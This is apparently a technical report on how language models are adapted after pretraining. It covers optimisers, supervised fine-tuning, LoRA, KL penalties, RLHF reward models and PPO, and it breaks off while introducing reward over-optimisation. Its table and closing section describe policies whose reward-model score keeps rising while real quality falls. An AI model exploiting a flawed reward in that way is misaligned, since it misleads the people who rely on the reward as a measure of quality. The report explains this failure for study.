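# Objectives and optimisation methods for adapting language models after pretraining

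## What pretraining optimises and which tools it passes on

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the network's weights (also called parameters). Current models have billions of weights, and training means adjusting them.

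Developers train language models in two phases. Pretraining uses a very large body of general text and isn't aimed at a particular task. Post-training is everything afterwards, and the survey *Large Language Models Post-training* (2025) describes it as refining and adapting a pretrained model for specific tasks or user requirements. A developer may train the model on human preferences, make it forget some material (unlearning) or fit it to a single user (personalisation). These jobs mostly reuse the methods of pretraining, so this report describes those methods first.

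### The next-token loss and its gradient

The objective, or loss, is the quantity that training lowers or raises. In pretraining it is the cross-entropy of the next token:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for all the tokens before it. Only the probability of the token that came next enters the sum. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, the position adds 0.11 to the total (with natural logarithms). A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.01 adds 4.61, so confident mistakes increase the total sharply. Nobody has to label the data, because the text supplies the right answer at every position.

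The gradient $g$ has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight rises. If the entry is positive, a small enough decrease in the weight lowers the loss. Computing the whole gradient takes about as much computation as evaluating the loss (Kingma and Ba, 2014, *Adam*), which makes the approach practical with billions of weights. In practice, each gradient comes from a small random batch of the data, so it is noisy.

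### Four optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The simplest is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts from each weight its gradient times a fixed learning rate $\eta$. The usual alternatives add a running average of past gradients (momentum, $m$), a running average of squared gradients ($v$), or both.

| Optimiser | What it keeps between steps | The step |
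|---|---|---|
| SGD | nothing | $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$ |
| SGD with momentum | $m \leftarrow \mu m + g$ | $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta m$ |
| RMSProp | $v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2$ | $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g/(\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon)$ |
| AdamW | $m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g$, and $v$ as in RMSProp | $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \hat m/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon) - \eta\lambda\theta$ |

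Momentum smooths out noise and builds up speed where successive gradients agree. With $\mu = 0.9$ and a constant gradient, $m$ climbs towards ten times $g$. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives each weight its own effective learning rate. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes RMSProp as AdamW without momentum, and SGD with momentum as AdamW without the adaptive learning rates. The final term, $\eta\lambda\theta$, is weight decay; without it the last row is plain Adam. The hats mark a bias correction. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small in the early steps. Adam compensates by dividing $m$ by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $v$ by $1-\beta_2^t$ at step $t$.

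Take two weights with gradients 1 and 0.01, and a learning rate of 0.001. SGD moves the first by 0.001 and the second by 0.00001, a ratio of 100 to 1. For Adam, with Kingma and Ba's default settings ($\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$), the first step goes like this:

- $m$ is $0.1g$, and the correction divides it by 0.1, so $\hat m = g$.
- $v$ is $0.001g^2$, and the correction divides it by 0.001, so $\hat v = g^2$.
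- The step is therefore $0.001 \times g/(|g| + 10^{-8})$.

That comes to 0.001 for the first weight and 0.000999999 for the second. The size of the gradient has cancelled, leaving only its sign. (Without the bias correction, both steps would have been more than three times as long.)

On later steps, the size of Adam's update depends on whether the gradients agree. Suppose the first weight's gradient flips from 1 to −1 on the second step. Then $\hat m$ is about −0.05 while $\hat v$ is still 1, so Adam moves the weight by only a twentieth of a full step. Had the gradient stayed at 1, the weight would have moved the full 0.001 again. Kingma and Ba call $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ a signal-to-noise ratio, though they admit this stretches the term, and observe that $\eta$ roughly caps how far any weight can move in one step. This makes a sensible learning rate much easier to guess in advance.

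Optimisers that keep running averages need more memory. SGD stores nothing between steps, momentum and RMSProp store one extra number per weight, and AdamW stores two. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) calculates the memory needed for mixed-precision training, in which the main computation uses 16-bit numbers but the optimiser works in 32 bits. Each weight takes 2 bytes, plus 2 for its gradient, 4 for a precise master copy, 4 for $m$ and 4 for $v$. The total is 16 bytes per weight, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same convention. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, takes 3 GB to store and at least 24 GB to train with Adam, before counting the intermediate results of the computation. By the same accounting, SGD would need 12 GB, and momentum or RMSProp 18 GB.

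Dereich, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Adam symmetry theorem*, collected the pretraining optimisers of prominent language models. Every disclosed optimiser was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon, a newer method that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Developers who used Muon still trained the bias terms with AdamW.

The theorem in the paper's title gives a mild reason for caution about Adam. For a simple quadratic problem with two-valued data and a suitably shrinking learning rate, Adam converges to the true minimum if and only if the data are symmetrically distributed, whereas SGD converges to it either way. Language-model losses are far more complex. Dereich and colleagues roughly estimate that, in one typical setting, Adam's extra error stays below the ordinary error until the learning rate drops to about 0.0000024.

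### Schedules, clipping and weight decay

Almost nobody holds the learning rate constant. A typical schedule raises it from near zero over the first steps (warm-up), while the running averages are still unreliable, and then lowers it for the rest of the run. One common shape is cosine annealing, which after warm-up follows

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\text{end}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\text{peak}} - \eta_{\text{end}})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

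so that the rate falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the end. In the list that Dereich and colleagues compiled, GPT-3 went from a peak of $6\times10^{-5}$ down to $6\times10^{-6}$, and DeepSeek-V3 from $2.2\times10^{-4}$ to $7.3\times10^{-6}$. One might expect Adam to make schedules redundant, since it already adapts the rate for each weight. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, found otherwise: a global schedule on top of Adam improved their results substantially, and cosine annealing beat both a fixed rate and a stepwise drop.

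Gradient clipping deals with the occasional batch that produces an enormous gradient. The trainer picks a maximum length $c$, often 1, and shrinks any longer gradient to that length:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

A gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping with $c = 1$ scales it to (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction. With Adam, clipping also limits how much one batch with an unusually large gradient can distort $m$ and $v$ over many later steps.

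Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) gives its purpose as controlling the growth of the weights and preventing overfitting, meaning a close fit to the training data that does not carry over to new data. The older method, L2 regularisation, adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss and hence $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient. For plain SGD the two methods are the same after rescaling $\lambda$ by the learning rate. For Adam they differ, because the division by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ also applies to the added term. If the two weights from the earlier example, with typical gradients of 1 and 0.01, are equal and $\lambda$ is small, L2 regularisation shrinks the second about 100 times as hard as the first, for no good reason. Loshchilov and Hutter's AdamW, where the W stands for weight decay, applies the decay outside the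 division, so every weight shrinks by the same fraction.

They reported a 15% relative improvement in test error, but on image classifiers. Language-model developers adopted the method anyway, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives $\lambda = 0.1$ as the typical value. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which some later stages of training use, a thousand steps of this decay shrink a weight by about 0.1%. The decay also pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values, so it does little to keep an adapted model close to where it started.

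### Supervised fine-tuning

The most direct way to adapt a pretrained model is to go on training it on examples of good answers. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", a pretrained model may well continue with more questions about capitals, since lists of questions are common in text. After SFT it answers that the capital is Paris. The example comes from Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, which also sets out how little changes technically. The loss is the same cross-entropy. Trainers merely mask the prompt $x$, so that only the tokens of the answer $y$ count:

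$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The settings do change after pretraining. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was pretrained in its 7-billion-weight version with batches of 1,024 rows of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens per step. For post-training, the batch was 256 prompts, most of them much shorter than a full row, and the peak learning rate fell from $3\times10^{-4}$ to $1\times10^{-5}$. Lambert writes that the learning rate usually falls by one to two orders of magnitude, and he attributes this to the smaller batches, the smaller datasets and the good starting point. This is not a fixed rule, and Olmo 3 used a higher rate of $5$ to $8\times10^{-5}$ for SFT, partly because its software packed several examples into each row, which effectively made the batches larger.

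### LoRA: training a small correction

Full fine-tuning with AdamW needs the 16 bytes per weight all over again, and it leaves behind a complete second copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the pretrained weights and train a small correction. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted matrix is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the scale. The rank $r$ is small, sometimes only 1 or 2. The pair $B$ and $A$ is a LoRA adapter (the name stands for low-rank adaptation). For a square matrix of width 12,288, the width of GPT-3, full fine-tuning trains about 151 million numbers, whereas LoRA at $r = 4$ trains 98,304.

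$A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so $BA$ is zero and training begins exactly at the pretrained model. Only the adapter needs gradients and optimiser averages. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. When they adapted only two attention matrices in each layer, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W_0$, and the model then runs as fast as the original.

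LoRA is based on the assumption that adaptation needs only a low-rank change to the weights. The assumption held on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, where the small model RoBERTa base averaged 87.2 with 0.3 million trained weights and 86.4 with full fine-tuning of all 125 million. The second figure comes from earlier publications, so the gap of 0.8 is weak evidence that LoRA is better, but LoRA clearly was not far behind. A pretrained model needs only a small adjustment for these tasks, so success on them does not guarantee success where the model has to absorb a lot of new material.

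### KL divergence: measuring how far a model has moved

Weights are a poor measure of change, since a tiny shift in some of them can alter behaviour a great deal and a large shift in others hardly at all. Post-training methods therefore often compare the output probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution $P$ to a distribution $Q$ is

$$\text{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

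The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose a question allows only the answers yes and no. The pretrained model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the new model gives yes 0.9 and no 0.1. With the new model first, the divergence is $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2 \approx 0.37$. With the pretrained model first, it is $0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$.

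So direction matters most at the extremes. If the new model never answered no, the first figure would rise only to 0.69, but the second would be infinite. A penalty with the new model first therefore stays fairly small when an old answer is lost, but becomes large when the new model starts giving answers that had almost no probability under the old one.

Pretraining minimises expected cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence KL(p_text ‖ p_model) plus a constant that does not depend on the model's weights. Lowering the loss therefore moves the model's distribution towards that of the text.

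### What changes after pretraining

In classic reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and reward, starting from random behaviour, so it has no existing abilities to lose. A pretrained model already has most of the abilities that anyone wants from it, and Lambert concludes that training must not let it drift too far from its starting point. The policy is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Trainers measure drift by comparing the policy with the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point.

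Adaptation data are also scarce. Pretraining corpora run to trillions of tokens, while InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, had 33,000 prompts for its preference data, and a single user may supply only a handful of examples. Each example can also carry less information. Mukherjee and colleagues contrast SFT, which trains the model on every token of the answer, with reinforcement learning, which may give a whole answer a single score.

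Like pretraining, SFT raises the likelihood of given text, but most later post-training methods have a different target. Training with human feedback aims for a high score from a reward model, which is a second model trained on people's comparisons between answers. Unlearning aims to lower the likelihood of some text. It uses a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, on which behaviour should stay the same.

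| | Objective | Data | Constraint | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human feedback** | Raise the reward model's score | People's comparisons between answers | Small KL divergence, policy first, from the reference model | Over-optimisation: the score keeps rising while real quality falls |
| **Unlearning** | Raise the loss on the forget set | A forget set and a retain set | Unchanged behaviour on the retain set | Relearning: the material returns after a little further training |
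| **Personalisation** | Raise the likelihood or reward of answers that suit one user | That user's few texts, ratings or choices | A small adapter, or closeness to the shared model | Overfitting to a few examples, with loss of shared abilities |

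## 2017 to 2022: human feedback as reward maximisation near the starting model

Supervised fine-tuning needs examples of good answers. For many tasks, people can recognise a good result much more easily than they can produce one, and nobody knows how to write a formula that scores results correctly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids both problems. People compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Four papers developed this method between 2017 and 2022.

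### Four papers

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked with simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices while training the policy to maximise the reward it predicted. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

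Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a pretrained version of GPT-2. They used 5,000 comparisons to train it to continue stories in a happier tone, and labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. Summarisation went less well. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied from the source, taking 98% of its sentences directly from the text when summarising news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, perhaps because they used copying as a quick check of accuracy.

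Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore put a lot of work into the labelling. They trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and collected comparisons in large batches so that they could check quality. On Reddit posts, people preferred their 1.3-billion-weight model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only with SFT. Some of the gain came from longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-weight version's summaries about 65% of the time.

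Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the recipe from summaries to almost anything that OpenAI's customers asked for. The result was InstructGPT, and they trained it in three steps:

1. SFT on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of good answers.
2. Reward-model training on rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, where the reward model does the scoring.

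Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Training the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

| | Policy | One human judgement | Limit on drift from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Small networks for games and robots | Better of two clips | None, since training starts from scratch |
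| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2, 774 million weights | Best of four texts | KL penalty, with a fixed or adjustable weight |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights | Better of two summaries | KL penalty, weight 0.05 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights | Ranking of four to nine answers | KL penalty, weight 0.02, plus pretraining data |

### From comparisons to a reward

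People are bad at giving consistent marks out of ten. Ziegler and colleagues found this in early experiments, and on artificial tasks they found comparisons almost as useful as absolute scores. To turn comparisons into scores, all four papers use the Bradley–Terry model from 1952 or a close relative of it. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two outputs, the model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

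$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one will beat the other.

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number instead of a probability for every token. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, its loss is

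$$L(r) = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is again cross-entropy, but over two outcomes instead of a whole vocabulary. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 higher than the other, the loss is 0.31 and its gradient with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.27. If it scores the preferred answer 1 lower, the loss is 1.31 and the magnitude is 0.73. Comparisons that the model gets wrong therefore have the most influence on training.

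People also make mistakes that don't depend on how close the options are. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person chooses at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. Trainers therefore have to set the zero point themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

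Rankings supply more comparisons for the same reading time, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass because each answer appeared in many pairs. They fixed this by putting all the pairs for a prompt into the same training step. This also took less compute, because the reward model processed each answer only once.

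The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the models predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have.

### The objective and its optimum

With a reward model in hand, one could simply train the policy to get the highest score. Ziegler and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the later papers kept it:

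$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for drifting from the reference model. The penalty keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, since its scores become unreliable on other answers. It also stops the policy from giving the same answer every time. In the story task, labellers judged only the tone, and the penalty also kept the text coherent.

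In practice, the trainer computes the penalty one answer at a time. Each sampled answer gets the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and the average of the second term over the policy's own answers is exactly $\beta$ times the KL divergence, policy first. The logarithm splits into a sum over tokens. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.3 where the reference model gives 0.1, that token costs $\beta\log 3$, or about 0.022 at InstructGPT's setting of $\beta = 0.02$.

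This objective has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues state without proof. The proof is short. For a fixed prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

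Now put this expression for $r$ into the objective. The two terms with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)} = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, whose probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled to sum to one.

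Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reward model gives them scores of 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the multipliers are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, so the products are 0.5, 1.087 and 0.739. Dividing each product by their sum, 2.326, gives the second row of the table.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average reward | KL from reference |
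|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Optimum, $\beta = 1$ | 0.215 | 0.467 | 0.318 | 1.10 | 0.26 |
| Optimum, $\beta = 0.2$ | 0.0002 | 0.026 | 0.974 | 1.97 | 2.14 |

With $\beta = 1$, the third answer has the highest reward, but the second is still the most likely because the reference model gives it four times the probability of the third. A policy that always gave the third answer would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, for a total of −0.30. Leaving the reference model unchanged gives 0.60, and the optimal policy gives 0.84. At $\beta = 0.2$, the penalty for the same drift is a fifth as large, and the optimal policy gives the third answer about 97% of the probability.

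If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the optimal policy does too, however high the answer's reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means little unless the reward scale is also known.

Real training runs stop well short of this optimum. At the optimum with $\beta = 0.02$, one extra point of reward would multiply an answer's odds by $e^{50}$, about $5\times10^{21}$. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best reward available at each level of KL divergence for a small model with an automatic reward for positive sentiment. After 2 million sampled continuations, their policies still earned clearly less than this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

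How far the policy drifts therefore depends on the whole run as well as on $\beta$. In one set of runs by Stiennon and colleagues, $\beta$ values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 gave final divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. For some experiments, they instead chose a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% per step to hold the policy there.

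### The policy gradient

Knowing the optimum doesn't provide a way to reach it, because nobody can list every possible answer and compute $Z$. Nor can the trainer send a gradient back from the reward model through the text, since text consists of discrete tokens. Policy-gradient methods avoid both obstacles by using only sampled answers and their rewards:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

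The identity follows from $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, with $R$ treated as a fixed number once the answer exists. SFT raises $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for an answer a person wrote. The policy gradient does the same for an answer the model has just produced, but weights the change by the reward, so a negative reward lowers the answer's probability. Training on answers newly generated by the current model is called on-policy training.

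In this simple form the gradient is very noisy. If the rewards for the three answers were 10, 11 and 12 instead of 0, 1 and 2, the optimum would be the same, but when the model sampled the first answer, the worst of the three, training would push its probability up with a weight of 10. Over many samples this evens out because the better answers get stronger pushes, but in a small batch it may not.

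The remedy is to subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward. The difference, called the advantage, is how much better an answer was than expected. Here the average is 10.6, so the weights become −0.6, 0.4 and 1.4. The expected gradient stays the same, because the baseline multiplies $\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)$, which is zero since the probabilities always add up to 1. But the gradient estimates become much less noisy. For the third answer's logit (its score before the network converts scores into probabilities), the variance of a one-sample estimate drops from about 12.6 to 0.14.

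The right baseline depends on the prompt and on how much of the answer the model has already written. In all three language-model papers, a learned value function estimates it after every token. If the estimated reward rises from 0.6 before a token to 0.9 after it, that token gets credit of about 0.3, minus any KL penalty. The usual formula, generalised advantage estimation, also adds a weighted sum of the changes at later tokens.

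Ziegler and colleagues used one network for both the policy and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks and started the value function as a copy of the reward model. When the two shared weights, early updates to the value function could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. The separate network uses more memory, and a full run needs four models: the policy, reference model, reward model and value function.

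### PPO's clipped ratio

Generating answers is slow, so trainers want to take several optimiser steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the batch no longer comes from the current policy, and repeated steps on the plain policy gradient often lead to destructively large changes. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a fix that all three language-model papers adopted. Their method, PPO, works with the ratio between a token's probability now and its probability when the model sampled it:

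$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and maximises, with $\hat A_t$ as the estimated advantage of token $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$, the value used for InstructGPT, and a token that had a probability of 0.10 when the model sampled it.

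- If its advantage is positive, the objective rewards a higher probability up to 0.12. Beyond that the clipped term is constant, and the token contributes no more gradient.
- If its advantage is negative, the same thing happens once the probability has fallen to 0.08.
- If its advantage is negative but its probability has risen to 0.15, perhaps as a side effect of updates for other tokens, the minimum selects the unclipped term. The gradient is still there and pushes the probability back down.

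Clipping ignores a change in the ratio only when that change would raise the objective. The ratio can still leave the clipping range, because updates for other tokens change the same weights.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version that used a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74. Without either, the average was −0.39, worse than random. The policies were networks with only two hidden layers of 64 units each, so the results are weak evidence about which method suits a language model.

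PPO's clip and the KL penalty in RLHF both limit how much the policy changes, but relative to different models. The clip compares the policy with the version of itself that produced the current batch. That version changes with every new batch, so hundreds of small permitted steps can add up to a large change. The KL penalty compares the policy with a fixed reference model, so it limits the total change.

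### What came over from pretraining

Most of the optimisation methods were already familiar. Schulman and colleagues recommended Adam over SGD for PPO, and Ouyang and colleagues trained every InstructGPT model with plain Adam rather than AdamW, setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$. With this $\beta_2$, the average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 20 steps, compared with roughly 1,000 at Kingma and Ba's default of 0.999. The SFT and reward models used cosine learning-rate schedules, while reinforcement learning used a constant learning rate after a short warm-up.

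For reinforcement learning on the largest model, Ouyang and colleagues tried learning rates of $2.55\times10^{-6}$ and $3.74\times10^{-6}$, roughly 16 to 24 times lower than GPT-3's pretraining peak. On the smaller models, every PPO run with a learning rate above about $8\times10^{-6}$ diverged unless it also included pretraining data.

### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues added pretraining data to InstructGPT's training because, after PPO, the model followed instructions better but did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests. They called this an alignment tax, meaning a loss of ability that comes with training a model to do what people want. They worried that a high tax would encourage people to use the more capable but unaligned model.

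Their remedy was to continue pretraining during reinforcement learning. They added a third term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

The new term is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, because training maximises this objective. For every answer used in reinforcement learning, the model also trained on eight pieces of text from GPT-3's pretraining data. Each step added the reinforcement learning gradient to the pretraining gradient multiplied by $\gamma = 27.8$. The extra text doubled the training time.

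These are the results for the 175-billion-weight models when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning with numbers in a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
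| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

F1 and BLEU measure overlap with a correct answer, and higher is better. Mixing eliminated the decline in scores on SQuAD and HellaSwag and about three quarters of the decline on DROP and translation. Labellers liked the answers about as much as before.

Without worked examples in the prompt, the picture is less good. DROP fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 13.1 after PPO, and mixing brought it back only to 15.2. The SFT-only model scored 15.8 on the same test, so reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause of that drop. (The comparison isn't exact, as PPO started from a different SFT model that had seen the demonstrations fewer times and had some pretraining data mixed in.)

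Ouyang and colleagues also tested a stronger KL penalty without pretraining data, using the 1.3-billion-weight model and the original GPT-3 as the reference. Even at $\beta = 2$, a hundred times the usual value, performance on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty counts only the policy's answers to customers' prompts. A policy can stay close to GPT-3 on those and still lose ability on French news or reading tests. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of material than the customers' prompts.

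The penalty was still necessary. Labellers gave poor ratings both with no penalty and with $\beta = 2$, and the best ratings with $\beta$ at about 0.01 to 0.02.

Mixing in pretraining data also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common misconceptions, compared with PPO alone. Average scores across tests obscure this drop. On the test's automatic version, the 1.3-billion-weight model gave true and informative answers 19% of the time before post-training, 52% after PPO and 29% after PPO with pretraining data. For the largest model, the drop was much smaller, from 75% to 69%. Pretraining text contains many misconceptions, and training on it again may have brought some of them back along with the useful abilities. The protection that mixing gave those abilities also faded with longer training. When Ouyang and colleagues trained a small model for twice as long, its DROP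 and SQuAD scores began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

### What current recipes keep

RLHF once made up nearly all of post-training but is now one part of it. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert divides post-training into SFT, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check replaces the reward model. RLHF still dominates preference fine-tuning, which he describes as mostly about style and hard-to-quantify preferences, with a smaller gain in capabilities.

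He still describes the three steps of InstructGPT as the basic pipeline: training a model that can follow questions, training a reward model on human preferences, and applying reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores. Researchers now have more algorithms to choose from for the last step. PPO remains the usual point of comparison, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) presents PPO's clipped ratio and learned value function as standard background before proposing to drop the clipping. GRPO, a popular alternative, does not use a value function.

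Lambert also still covers both older safeguards against drift, with the KL penalty as the main one and pretraining gradients among the other tools. Both are therefore standard techniques, but this isn't evidence that most developers now use either. Pretraining gradients are harder to adopt because they double the training time at InstructGPT's settings and require the pretraining data, which people adapting someone else's model often don't have.

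## 2022 onwards: what happens when the reward is optimised too far

In pretraining, the text that defines the loss stays the same whatever the model does, so measuring the loss on held-out text will reveal overfitting. A reward model has no such fixed test. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the reward model's error decision-dependent, because optimisation changes the policy's answers and so determines where the reward model has to extrapolate.

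An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a reward model can look accurate and still mislead. The reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that only the third answer has, so the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Only about 4% of randomly sampled pairs include the third answer, so a test on such pairs would show high accuracy. Here is what the optimal policy does as the weight $\beta$ of the KL penalty falls:

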